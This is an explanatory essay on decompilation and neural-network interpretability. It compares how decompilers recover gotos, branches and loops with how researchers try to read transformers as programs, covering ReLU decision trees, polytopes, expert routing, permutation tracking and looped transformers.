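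SAILR's result is harder to interpret. It printed fewer than half as many gotos as Hex-Rays but came no closer to the source. The difference between mean distances of 22.52 and 22.64 is too small to mean anything, because the estimate for one large function was 306 when the exact distance was 4. Phoenix matches SAILR's mean with three times as many gotos. This can happen because a goto is just an edge in the graph, and replacing it with a `break` or an else branch can leave the graph unchanged. Merging the compiler's duplicates should reduce the distance, but on 953 coreutils functions, adding the steps that undo optimisations cut the gotos from 1,410 to 666 while the total distance rose slightly, from 40,384 to 40,489.

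Basque and colleagues reasonably take the result as a sign that SAILR removes gotos without damaging the structure. They also report that SAILR sometimes merges blocks that the compiler never duplicated. The evidence does not support their broader claim that SAILR's output is significantly closer to the original code.

A goto count close to the source's doesn't prove that the decompiled structure matches the source, because the gotos may be different ones. In a test on unoptimised code, the source had 1,000 gotos and SAILR's output had 426, so at least 574 of the programmers' gotos were missing. Basque and colleagues acknowledge that the binary doesn't show which of several possible sources the programmer wrote, just as it doesn't show whether a loop was a `for` or a `while`.

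### Asking readers

Closeness to the source is worth having only if the source is good. Basque and colleagues assume that it is in popular, well-maintained projects. Behner and colleagues object that malware may come from badly written source, or from source that its author deliberately obscured before compiling it. They want the most comprehensible output, whether or not it resembles the original. (Several of them developed dewolf with that aim.)

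Simple counts are a poor substitute for human readers in judging how readable decompiled code is. *dewolf* (Enders, Behner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. The developers of rev.ng used this measure in their evaluation. If a decompiler copies a block with several predecessors and one successor, the complexity stays the same however long the block is. Copying a block with no successor can even lower it.

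In *A Human-Centric Approach For Binary Code Decompilation*, Yakdan (2018) describes what he calls the first user study of decompilers for malware analysis, which he had presented earlier with Dechand and colleagues (2016). Students trained in malware analysis and professional analysts worked on six reverse-engineering tasks based on real malware that independent experts supplied. The study compared Hex-Rays, DREAM and DREAM++, a version of DREAM with simpler expressions, simpler control flow and variable names based on how the code uses each variable. Participants solved three times as many tasks with DREAM++ as with Hex-Rays, and twice as many as with DREAM.

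Neither DREAM nor DREAM++ produces gotos, so something else must explain the doubling between them. Because the study changed expressions, control flow and names together, it cannot show which mattered most. Still, it is good evidence that removing gotos is only part of making code readable.

dewolf began as a reimplementation of DREAM++. Its developers ran three online surveys, in October 2020, April 2021 and October 2021, with 37, 44 and 54 complete responses. The participants were mostly students and colleagues, plus some professional reverse engineers.

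- In the first survey, each person saw one decompiler's version of the Ackermann function, a short recursive function, and had to work out what it returns for given inputs. Enders and colleagues found no serious differences in comprehension between their reimplementation, Hex-Rays and Ghidra. This sits awkwardly with the threefold difference in the earlier study, although the Ackermann function may be too short to show one. Participants disliked deep nesting but had no clear preference about gotos.
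- In the second, participants read dewolf's output for a function that generates internet addresses, as malware does to contact its operators. More than 60% recognised its purpose, and slightly more than 70% answered at least half of the questions correctly. Since nobody answered the same questions from another decompiler's output, this shows only that people could understand dewolf's.
- In the third, everyone saw the output of dewolf, Hex-Rays and Ghidra for one function, in random order and under pseudonyms. dewolf came first for 83% of those who ranked them, Hex-Rays for 16% and Ghidra for 1%.

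The function in the third survey converts binary numbers to hexadecimal, using a switch with the cases 0, 1, 10, 11 and so on up to 1111. When case values are this far apart, GCC can compile the switch into a tree of comparisons instead of a jump table. Hex-Rays and Ghidra produced more deeply nested code. Dewolf rebuilt the switch, and 44 participants praised it for this. Enders and colleagues conclude that decompilers needn't follow the structure of the machine code if another structure is easier to read.

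The example supports that conclusion, but it doesn't distinguish between the two standards, because the original source also contained a switch. Another part of the survey comes closer, by asking participants to choose between equivalent versions of a function, one of which moved some of the code into a new, artificial function. In some scenarios a majority preferred the version that clearly departed from the machine code, though others complained that a decompiler shouldn't alter a program's structure. The survey didn't test whether the preferred version led to better answers.

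Enders and colleagues acknowledge that few professionals took part in their surveys, that participants rated their own skill, and that the ranking covers a single function, which the decompiler's developers wrote for the purpose. They do not claim that dewolf is better in general.

### The argument from the missing source

Applying SAILR's method to a trained network would require a source program and a known, finite set of transformations that leads from that program to the network. If the network looks tangled because training has distorted a simpler program, one could then list the distortions and undo them, which would appeal to anyone who wants to read the network as a program.

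SAILR can run on malware whose source is unavailable. But "closer to the source" only has meaning if a source existed. Basque and colleagues also needed other programs, for which they had both source and binary, to find out which gotos were spurious.

SAILR's list of nine causes also required a compiler that could be inspected, since each cause was traced to particular parts of GCC. The list transferred well to compilers that work in similar ways. On 433 coreutils functions compiled with three versions of GCC and with Clang, SAILR printed between 152 and 170 gotos, compared with about 450 for Hex-Rays. On 45 functions from Microsoft's compiler, SAILR printed 12 and Hex-Rays 14, and SAILR's total distance from the source was slightly worse. That sample is small, and Hex-Rays may have special patterns for Windows programs, but a smaller advantage is what one would expect when a compiler's transformations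 are not on the list.

Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, begins with random parameters. At each step it measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how the error depends on each parameter, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that should reduce the error. As Olah pointed out, source code plays no part in this. The program that produced the training examples can't stand in for the source, because the network may learn a different algorithm that gives the same answers. The small transformer that learned modular addition uses Fourier transforms, although a single line of code can generate all the correct answers. A decompiler that aimed for closeness to that line would describe the wrong algorithm.

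The second requirement needs more care because the steps of gradient descent are known, and a developer could record them all. But a training step is meant to change the network's behaviour, while a compiler pass preserves the program's. Undoing jump threading therefore gives an equivalent program that is easier to read, whereas undoing a training step gives an earlier network that behaves differently. Undoing every step gives the random weights that training started from.

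When there is no original source to compare against, rebuilt structure has to be judged by its behaviour and readability. Behaviour has to mean more than matching outputs. A decompiler translates the instructions in the binary, so it doesn't replace a slow sorting routine with a shorter and faster one. A program that describes a network could give the right outputs and read well, yet describe a method the network doesn't use. It should also predict what happens when someone changes a quantity inside the network, since one reason for wanting such a program is to change the network's mechanisms.

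### Could regularities of training replace the compiler?

Training is not arbitrary, and an objector could say that its regularities might do the compiler's job. Some regularities are exact and follow from the architecture. In the formula for attention weights, the matrices Q and K occur only as the product QᵀK. For any invertible matrix M, replacing K by MK and Q by (M⁻¹)ᵀQ leaves that product unchanged:

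```
((M⁻¹)ᵀQ)ᵀ · MK  =  Qᵀ · M⁻¹ · M · K  =  QᵀK
```

So anyone reading the network can ignore the separate values of Q and K and study their product. The neurons of an MLP can also be reordered without effect, as long as their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. These are known transformations that preserve behaviour, as the objection requires. They remove arbitrary detail from the description, but none of the equivalent networks is the original from which the others came.

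Other regularities, such as induction heads and possibly superposition, concern what networks learn. Researchers could imitate the GCC experiment by training the same architecture repeatedly with one setting changed and comparing the results. This might show what causes a structure, but it would not show that the structure is a distortion. That would require an undistorted version for comparison, which the C file provided in the GCC experiment.

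Basque and colleagues suggest using machine learning to predict the most suitable structure where a binary allows several. But training such a model requires binaries paired with their source code. For networks, someone would have to create pairs of programs and parameters. Writing programs and converting them directly into parameters would produce true pairs, but these would reflect how the converter implements programs, which may differ from how gradient descent does. Training networks on the outputs of known programs would use gradient descent, but the network may not learn the program's method, as modular addition shows.

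Regularities of training are more like the patterns in Phoenix, which require no source code. Experiments can test whether an interpretation of a pattern in a network is right, for example by altering the output of a suspected induction head and checking whether the model stops continuing repeated sequences. If two interpretations pass every such test, the regularity gives no reason to call either one the original, so the choice between them must be based on readability.

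## Branches in code and in transformer layers

A program branches when control goes one way and the code on the other side does not run. Selection gets the same answer differently: the program computes both sides, and a condition picks which result to keep. Here are both versions of a function that returns the distance between two numbers:

```
branch                        selection
if (x > y)  d = x - y         f = x - y
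else        d = y - x         g = y - x
                              c = (x > y)
                              d = c ? f : g      (f if c is true, g if not)
```

With x = 7 and y = 3, the branching version does one subtraction and returns 4. The selecting version does both subtractions and discards the −4. The selecting version can be a single basic block because many processors have an instruction that copies a value only if a condition holds.

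Compilers turn the first form into the second by if-conversion, which J. R. Allen, Kennedy and colleagues described in *Conversion of Control Dependence to Data Dependence* (1983). They developed it for vector machines, which apply one operation to many numbers at once and so can't jump separately for each number. After the conversion, the condition is an ordinary value that later instructions read. The conversion is safe only if running the unneeded side does no harm. In `if (n != 0) mean = total / n`, a compiler can't simply do the division first, because the program might crash when n = 0. A forward pass contains nothing that prints or writes to a disk, so the main drawback of computing both sides there is the extra time.

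Selection can also be plain arithmetic, with c as a number:

```
d = c·f + (1 − c)·g
```

In the example, f = 4 and g = −4. When c = 1, the formula correctly gives 4. When c = 0.9, it gives 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2, which is neither x − y nor y − x. Later steps must then use a number that the original function would never return for these inputs. Such errors can build up. If ten successive selections each give a weight of 0.9 to the intended side, the intended path ends up with 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of the weight.

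### If-statements made of ReLUs

People sometimes describe a neural network as a huge pile of if-statements. The best case for this comes from networks whose neurons use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two short identities show what it can do:

```
max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)
|x − y|   = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)
```

The second is the distance function from above, built from two neurons. It is exact because a ReLU multiplies its input z by either 1 or 0.

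A ReLU can also obey a condition computed elsewhere in the network. Suppose that p is 0 or 1, and that f and g always lie between 0 and some limit M. Then

```
ReLU( f − M·(1 − p) ) + ReLU( g − M·p )
```

equals f when p = 1 and g when p = 0, since the side that should be off gets pushed to zero or below. This works only if p is clean. With M = 10, f = 4, g = 2 and p = 0.9, the result is 3: g has disappeared as intended, but f has lost a quarter of its size.

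The claim about if-statements correctly describes the function the network computes, but not the operations it executes. The network does all of a neuron's multiplications even when the ReLU returns zero, so each neuron is a selection between the ReLU's input, z, and 0.

### Unfolding the selections into a tree

One could still take the claim literally and write out all the ifs. Each ReLU is either on or off, so n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations, called activation patterns. For any one pattern, each ReLU multiplies its input by a fixed 0 or 1, so the whole network reduces to a linear function plus a constant.

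How many patterns occur depends on the size of the input. If the input is a point in a plane, each neuron in the first layer switches on along a line. The nth line crosses the n − 1 earlier lines, which divide it into n pieces, and each piece cuts one region in two. If no two lines are parallel and no three meet in a point, the number of regions is

```
1 + (1 + 2 + ... + n)  =  1 + n + n(n−1)/2
```

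That makes 7 regions for three neurons, which have 8 possible patterns, and 56 for ten neurons, which have 1,024. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (Su and Liu, 2026) gives the general formula for d input dimensions, which is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, j) from j = 0 to j = d. When d is at least n, the sum is 2ⁿ, so a layer with 768 inputs and 768 neurons can have 2⁷⁶⁸ regions, which is more than 10²³¹. Later layers divide the regions again, so two layers of three neurons on a plane can produce up to 49.

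*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) turns this into a procedure for converting a network into a decision tree with exactly the same outputs. The tree has one level per neuron. Each node tests the original input to determine whether that level's neuron is on, and each leaf holds the linear function for the pattern of on and off neurons that leads to it.

For a small network the result is easy to read. Aytekin trained one with two hidden layers of two neurons to compute y = x² from 5,000 examples between −2.5 and 2.5. (The neurons were leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by 0.3 instead of 0, so they still have two linear pieces.) The full tree had 16 leaves. Many were impossible to reach, for example because a node asked whether x < 0.32 when an earlier one had already established that x < −1.16. After cleaning, five remained:

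```
if      (x < -1.16)  y = -3.67x - 3.22
else if (x <  0.11)  y = -1.00x - 0.12
else if (x <  0.32)  y =  2.37x - 0.50
else if (x <= 1)     y =  0.55x + 0.09
else                 y =  3.47x - 2.83
```

The network has not learned the symmetry of x², and beyond the outermost thresholds its output continues in a straight line, so at x = 3 it returns 7.58 instead of 9. The tree is a real branching program, in effect the reverse of if-conversion. Aytekin counts an average of 2.6 comparisons and 2 multiplications or additions per run of the tree, against 4 and 16 for the network.

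A neural network's equivalent decision tree becomes unreadable almost immediately as the network grows. A first layer of 64 neurons gives at least 2⁶⁴ branches, which Aytekin calls "already intractable". He hopes it will help to prune contradictory paths and leaves that no training example reaches. Removing contradictory paths is harmless, but removing the unreached leaves discards the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, which is a large part of what people hope to learn by reading the tree.

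2ⁿ is only an upper bound on the number of activation patterns. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) found in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that the number typically stays far below this bound before and during training, even on tasks where more regions would help. But even a number far below 2⁷⁶⁸ can be too many for a person to read through.

### What an exact tree leaves out

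Even if size were no obstacle, the tree would be a poor explanation, partly because its conditions are hard to interpret. In the x² example, a test like x < 0.11 is simple because there is only one input. With more inputs, each node tests a weighted sum of all of them. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster and more general conversion, but describes the resulting trees as "possibly too complex to understand". The paper uses the trees to calculate how much each input contributes to an output. These contributions are exact for a given leaf, but they don't describe a method.

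The tree also makes it hard to see which tests belong together. A neuron in the second layer has one set of weights in the network, but in the tree it appears at every node of its level, each time as a different test on the input, because the pattern in the first layer changes what reaches it. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves, because the branches share parameters. If a neuron detects closing quotation marks, someone reading the network has to work that out only once, while in the tree the same neuron is spread across thousands of unrelated-looking inequalities. To find out what happens when that neuron is switched off, a reader of the tree would have to change all of them. The tree therefore matches the network's behaviour perfectly but is nearly useless for predicting the effect of a change inside the network.

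Decompilers avoid this mistake. Ten ifs in a row have 1,024 paths, and a decompiler prints ten ifs. Printing the tree would mean copying every block until no two paths ever met, which Behner and colleagues considered unreadable even for ordinary functions. The equivalent for a ReLU layer is a list of n lines of the form "if z > 0, keep z, otherwise 0". That list is short and adds nothing to the weights, and the hard part is still to say what each z measures. (Huang and colleagues also need to prune their translated transformers before the programs are short enough to read.)

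In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) keep the regions but try to group them. They call each region a polytope and label it with a spline code, a list of zeros and ones that records which neurons are on. Two polytopes that share a boundary differ in whether one neuron is on, so they usually apply similar linear functions. Black and colleagues suggest that the unit of meaning is a group of nearby polytopes.

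Their evidence is mixed. When they clustered inputs to GPT-2 by spline code alone, they found clusters with a recognisable meaning, such as "http" with "https", or different words for groups of patients in medical trials. In an image classifier, boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and the untrained network showed no such pattern. They also predicted that the classifier would change its answer where a scaled-up activation crossed many boundaries, but this held only in part, as the answer often changed where there were few.

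A comment on the Alignment Forum version of *Interpreting neural networks through the polytope lens* points out that any ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even one with random weights. An untrained network also converts exactly into a decision tree, so the tree's existence is no evidence that training produced any conditions. The comparison with the untrained network is better evidence because it concerns where the boundaries are. Black and colleagues write that polytopes are "far more difficult to reason about than directions" and that they are not sure the gains outweigh the drawbacks.

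### Smooth activations and softmax

Everything so far assumes neurons with a sharp corner at zero. Many language models use smooth functions instead, such as the GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z:

| z | Multiplier | GELU(z) | ReLU(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 | 2.996 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.159 | −0.159 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.001 | −0.004 | 0 |

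The multiplier acts as c in the selection formula, with 0 as the other side. It selects one side almost completely when the input is far from zero and blends the two when the input is close to zero. There are no longer regions with a constant linear function. Aytekin intends his title claim to cover any activation function, but for smooth ones the tree needs infinitely many children at each node, which he concedes "might not be a useful result". The practical alternative is to approximate the curve with straight pieces, but the tree is then no longer exact, and Monke and colleagues warn that the number of pieces may grow too large for a conversion.

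Attention has the same problem. When a head attends to only two positions, softmax gives them weights c and 1 − c, where c depends on the gap between their scores. The gap must be about 2.2 for c = 0.9 and about 6.9 for c = 0.999, and no finite gap gives c = 1.

Theorists deal with this by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature and letting it shrink to zero. The weight on the leading position then behaves like this:

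| Temperature | Score gap of 2 | Score gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.999999998 | 0.73 |

As the softmax temperature approaches zero, the head copies from the single best position, which is a hard selection. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), which uses inverse temperature, likewise shows that each attention layer makes a hard decision for each token only as the softmax becomes arbitrarily sharp.

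A trained model runs at one fixed temperature, so these results describe an idealised version of it. Su and Liu show that the position with the highest score is the same at every temperature and that, away from ties, the difference between soft and hard attention shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls. Near a tie the difference can remain large, as the right-hand column shows. The counting problem also applies to hard attention. For N tokens, H heads and L layers, with fewer heads than dimensions, the maximum number of regions grows like N^(H·L), which is 10⁴³² for 1,000 tokens, 12 heads and 12 layers.

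To test whether a particular head selects one position, one can replace its largest attention weight with 1 and the rest with 0, then check whether the model's predictions change. If they don't, "copy from the best position" is a fair description of the head. Some heads will fail this test because they select imprecisely, but others may not be selecting at all. A head that gives a weight of 0.25 to each of four positions may be computing an average that later layers use, in which case there is no if-statement to recover.

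### Experts and early exits

Some transformers do contain real branches. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small matrix R, the router, decides which of them to run:

```
s    = R·x[i]
S    = the k experts with the highest scores in s
x[i] = x[i] + sum over e in S of g_e·Expert_e( x[i] )
```

The network doesn't run the experts outside S for that token. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. By Frances Allen's definition, such a forward pass has more than one basic block, and two prompts of equal length can cause different code to run. The layer thus branches when it selects experts, but if k is larger than 1, it still blends the chosen experts' outputs, with weights g_e.

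Early exit is the other exception. The designer attaches an output step to an intermediate layer and adds a rule such as "stop if the most likely token already has a probability above 0.95". When the rule applies, the later layers don't run, just as a `return` in the middle of a function skips the code after it.

A decompiler could structure both cases without a goto or a copied block. An early exit is an if with a return. An expert layer is a series of guarded blocks, like DREAM's output before it merges the guards. All the paths meet again at the same addition. When k = 1, the layer is an ordinary switch.

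The conditions are where the difficulty lies. For early exit, the designer wrote the condition, so it has a name, even if the reason for the model's confidence in a given case remains unknown. Training sets the router's conditions. It prefers expert a to expert b when

```
(r_a − r_b) · x[i] > 0
```

where r_a and r_b are the experts' rows in R. This is a weighted sum compared with zero, the same kind of test as in Aytekin's tree, except that it applies to the residual stream instead of the raw input. It might amount to "this token is a number" or "this is Python code", since directions in the residual stream can carry such features. It might equally be a mixture that no reader would have a word for. Developers also commonly train the router to spread tokens evenly across experts, which gives it a reason to divide a topic in two that has nothing to do with meaning. And where a layer picks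 8 experts out of 128, there are about 1.4 trillion possible choices of S, so finding a label for each expert would still leave open what the combinations do.

Calling part of a model an "expert" therefore doesn't show that it specialises, and neither does a list of similar-looking tokens. If someone claims that an expert handles Python, the condition "this is Python" should predict routing on text that wasn't used to form the claim. Sending Python tokens to a different expert should also damage the model's Python more than the same swap damages its other output. If the swap makes no difference, the model still executes a branch, but that branch is irrelevant to the algorithm.

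### Recovering branches from a dependence graph

Another reason to hope for branches in an ordinary transformer is that its forward pass is a dependence graph, in which each operation is connected to the operations whose results it needs. Compilers also use such graphs and can recover control flow from them. Weise, Crew and colleagues (1994), in *Value Dependence Graphs*, convert a program's control-flow graph into a graph of values, optimise that graph and convert it back. An if or a switch becomes a selector, a node that chooses among values, and a loop becomes a function that calls itself. Since their graphs compute a value only when something needs it, a selector can skip computing the values it doesn't choose.

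Bahmann, Reissmann and colleagues, in *Perfect Reconstructability of Control Flow from Demand Dependence Graphs*, prove that any control-flow graph can be converted to a demand dependence graph and recovered exactly, given the right evaluation order and variable names. Their graphs have two kinds of node for control flow. A γ-node (gamma) receives a condition and contains a separate subgraph for each possible outcome, only one of which runs. A θ-node (theta) contains the body of a loop and a condition for repeating it. To fit unstructured control flow into these nodes, the algorithm adds variables that record where control should go next, and it removes them when it converts the graph back. Bahmann and colleagues tested this on 14,321 functions from the C programs in a standard benchmark suite and recovered every control-flow graph. They treated every operation as if it had side effects,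 so that only one order was possible.

The method works because the γ- and θ-nodes still record where each choice and loop is, what its condition is, and which operations belong inside. A standard transformer's graph has only simple nodes for multiplication, addition and fixed nonlinear functions. Bahmann and colleagues note that a graph with no γ- or θ-nodes becomes straight-line code. Their algorithm would recover the experts of a mixture-of-experts layer, because the choice to run only certain experts is part of that graph. But for a choice of the form c·f + (1 − c)·g, it would output two multiplications, by c and 1 − c, and one addition. Recovering an if statement from these would require finding which directions in the residual stream hold c, f and g, and then showing that c stays close enough to 0 or 1.

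## Loops in code and in a network of fixed depth

Decompilers recognise a loop by its back edge, and the number of times the program follows that edge can depend on the data. In `sumUp` that number depends on n, but the binary contains only one copy of the loop body.

A standard forward pass is a single basic block, so it has no back edge. Early exit can end the pass sooner but can't return it to an earlier point. Transformers still solve many problems that a programmer would solve with a loop, so they must repeat the work in some way other than a loop within the pass.

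### A weighted sum instead of a loop over tokens

Suppose the input is a list of zeros and ones, and the task is to count the ones. A program can go through the list and add, while an attention head can give every token the same weight:

```
loop                         attention over n tokens
count = 0                    mean = x1/n + x2/n + ... + xn/n
for each x: count += x
```

For the list 1, 0, 1, 1, the head returns 0.75, and a model that also has access to n = 4 can convert this to 3. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash et al., 2022) shows that a single layer can also determine whether the count is odd or even. Attention adds up the ones, and the MLP maps the total to odd or even.

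This works because a sum is the same in any order. The MLP is an even simpler case, since it applies the same matrices to each position independently. "For each token, compute f" describes it correctly, except that `for` suggests an order that the computation doesn't have. When each iteration depends on the previous result and the order matters, a single weighted sum is not enough in general, but a network could use one layer per iteration.

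### Layers and unrolled loops

Compilers also write out iterations one after another. *Partial Compilation of ASP Programs* (2019) describes loop unrolling, in which the compiler removes the loop's test and jump and copies the body once per iteration. If the compiler doesn't know the number of iterations in advance, it has to keep the loop, but it can still put several iterations into each pass. *Optimal Software Pipelining using an SMT-Solver* (2026) gives an example with 1,024 iterations on a processor that can execute several instructions at once. Unrolling the loop four times cuts the running time from 4,096 cycles to 1,792 but makes the code 1.75 times as long.

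The copies of the loop body do the same thing to different data, so a tool can roll them back into a loop. Rocha, Petoumenos and colleagues (2022) built one that creates loops out of straight-line code by aligning pieces with the same structure. *RollBin* does this for binaries, using regular patterns in memory addresses to work out how many times the compiler copied the body. It has to handle reordered instructions and iterations that depend on one another.

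A transformer's layers look like unrolled code, because each one performs the same operations in the same order. But each layer has its own matrices. One can still write the layers of a 48-layer model as a loop:

```
for k in 1..48:  x = layer(x, W[k])
```

This is correct, but as a decompilation it achieves almost nothing, because everything that training stored is now in the table W.

Trained layers may still behave alike even though their numbers differ. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) tests this by replacing the layers of DINOv2, a pretrained image transformer, with a few blocks that each run several times in a row. A simple classifier that reads the new network's output reaches 96% of its original accuracy with two blocks and 98% with three. So layers can sometimes be rolled up, but the result is a new network trained to imitate the old one. *One Block, Multiple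 Depths* (2026) points out that this network still needs several distinct blocks and performs worse than the original.

### Composing eight permutations

Using one layer per iteration would limit a 12-layer model to about 12 iterations. Many loops need far fewer layers than that, as a shuffling game with three cups, A, B and C, shows. The move 231 puts the old second cup first, the old third cup second and the old first cup third. A loop applies eight moves like this:

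```
move          213  132  231  213  321  312  132  231
cups  ABC ->  BAC  BCA  CAB  ACB  BCA  ABC  ACB  CBA
```

The result, CBA, is what the single move 321 would have produced. To get 321 from the eight moves, a loop starts with the first move and composes it with the others one at a time. That takes seven steps, each of which has to wait for the previous one. It is also possible to combine neighbouring moves first:

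```
moves      213   132    231   213    321   312    132   231
round 1       231          321          132          321
round 2              132                       231
round 3                           321
```

This also takes seven compositions, but the four in the first round can happen at the same time, as can the two in the second. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so 100 moves take 7 rounds instead of 99 steps, and 1,000 moves take 10 instead of 999.

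The intermediate results also differ. The loop passes through CAB after the third move, but none of the three rounds computes that arrangement. The 231 on the right of round 2 is the combined effect of moves 5 to 8, so it describes a change rather than an arrangement of the cups.

Combining pairs works because composition is associative, so (ab)(cd) equals ((ab)c)d. Liu and colleagues apply the idea to any automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states whose next state depends on the current state and the next input. Each input corresponds to a table that lists the new state for every old one, and two consecutive tables combine into one. Almost any loop with a small state can therefore be combined in pairs. The tables become impractical for large states, since a loop that updates one arbitrary 32-bit number would need a table with about four billion entries.

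### Shortcuts and their weaknesses

Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. They prove that every automaton has a shortcut of logarithmic depth, and that constant depth is enough for a large class they call solvable, which includes shuffling three cups. An algebraic theorem by Krohn and Rhodes shows that solvable automata can be broken down into counters that wrap round and memory cells that inputs can overwrite, and a transformer can simulate each of these parts in one layer. Shuffling five cups is outside this class, and constant depth is impossible for it at large lengths unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, which most theorists doubt.

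To test whether training discovers shortcuts, they trained small GPT-2-like models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, some model exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. These accuracies are from the best of 20 training runs, and many runs were unstable.

The solutions did not generalize reliably. Models that tracked whether the number of ones was odd or even had trained on sequences in which about half of the inputs were ones. They became less accurate as that proportion changed, and they made errors on totals that had been rare in training. This is consistent with a model that counts the ones and then looks up whether the total is odd. A loop that flips one bit at each 1 would avoid these errors because it doesn't compute a total. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer sequences, while an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates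 its state one token at a time, stayed at 100% in both tests.

The results date from 2022 and concern small models, so they don't establish what current models can do. They also don't establish what mechanism the networks use. Liu and colleagues looked at attention patterns in a few models and explicitly did not claim that the networks had learned the constructions in the paper's proofs.

### How trained language models track permutations

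Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for the mechanism directly. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the arrangement after every move, using a million sequences, each of 100 permutations of three or five objects. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers.

What a model should have computed after each layer was worked out in advance for different algorithms. If the model applies one move per layer, then after layer l it should have the arrangement for only the first l moves. If it combines moves in pairs, it should have the arrangement for about 2^l moves. It could also finish sequences of moves of every length after the same small number of layers.

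One test used probes, simple classifiers trained to read the arrangement from the activations at a given layer. The other was activation patching. Li and colleagues ran the model on two sequences that differed only in the first move. During the second run, they replaced the activations for the first t positions at one layer with those from the first run, and checked whether the answer changed to match the first run's. This shows how far information about the first move has travelled by that layer. The information should advance one position per layer if the model works step by step, and the distance should double with each layer if the model combines moves in pairs.

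In both tests the growth was roughly exponential. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. With 12 layers and 100 moves, one move per layer could not have finished anyway, so the more informative result is that the models didn't all use the same alternative:

- Some combined moves in pairs.
- Others first computed the parity of the arrangement, meaning whether it takes an odd or an even number of swaps to reach it. They then worked out the rest in pairs.

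For three-object models in the second group, the probe gave the correct arrangement a probability of about one third from around the second layer. A probe that recovered only the parity would give the same probability, because three of the six arrangements have each parity. Some early attention heads in these models also concentrated on odd permutations. The strongest head clearly did so at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with at most 3.3% for any head in a three-object model of the first group.

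Li and colleagues caution that these signs are necessary for a mechanism but don't prove it, and that the real computation is probably more complicated. The attention patterns formed a tree, but one with redundant and crossing connections. It is also unknown whether language models use the same mechanisms to follow a situation described in ordinary text.

### How far a fixed number of layers can reach

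The usefulness of combining pairs depends on how long a sequence a given number of layers can process. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to run any finite automaton on n inputs, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph with n points, 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers are enough. This gives the following guaranteed sizes:

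| Layers | Inputs to an automaton | Points in a graph |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 80 | 262,144 | 2.1 billion |

(The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 for automata, apparently because it leaves out the rounding.) No fixed number of layers works for every input length, under the usual assumptions about circuits. But that limit matters little in practice if 80 layers can handle inputs of length a quarter of a million.

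These results concern what suitable weights could do, and training may not find such weights. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained models with 6 to 24 layers on sequences of up to 1,024 even permutations of five objects, and recorded the last position at which each model was still at least 95% accurate. Based on the best run for each depth, doubling the length required about 4.8 more layers. In models with six layers, doubling the width added only about seven positions. The figure of 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the 4 in the formula, which is good evidence that the models used depth efficiently, though not that they implemented the construction in the proof.

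Some loops probably can't be shortened like this. One example is evaluating an arbitrary logic circuit, which most theorists believe can't be done in logarithmic depth with a reasonable amount of hardware. On long inputs of this kind, a model needs to run its layers more than once.

### Loops around the forward pass

Text generation already does this. A forward pass scores the possible next tokens, and ordinary software chooses one, adds it to the text and runs the model again:

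```
do {
    scores = forward_pass(text)
    next   = choose(scores)
    text   = text + next
} while (next is not the end marker)
```

This loop has a back edge, its body is the entire network, and the number of repetitions depends on the data. A model that writes down the cups' arrangement after each move only has to apply one move per pass, because the text carries the state from one pass to the next. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out such steps and to favour recent tokens, and these models kept perfect accuracy on longer sequences. A reader can also see the state, but to confirm that the model uses what it writes, someone would have to alter the written state and check whether the later steps change.

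The second way is to repeat layers within the pass. Architectures that do this are called looped transformers, and *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) traces them to the Universal Transformer of 2019. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares two recent language models, Ouro and Huginn. Ouro runs its full stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn has two layers at the start, four in the middle that repeat, and two at the end. The number of repetitions is chosen when the model runs. Huginn stores 8 layers, and with 32 repetitions, as in *LoopCD* (2026), it executes 2 + 4·32 + 2 = 132. Some designs also learn when to stop, so the number of repetitions depends on the data, as in a `while` loop.

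A loop in the architecture may not correspond to a loop in the algorithm. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) examined four looped language models on school mathematics problems. In three of them, the activations after each layer soon hardly changed from one repetition to the next. In every repetition, most of the models also went through the same stages that an ordinary model goes through over its whole depth. This looks more like a program that keeps improving an estimate than one that handles the next item on a list. In its survey of earlier work, *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes the evidence for a literal hidden chain of reasoning steps as mixed.

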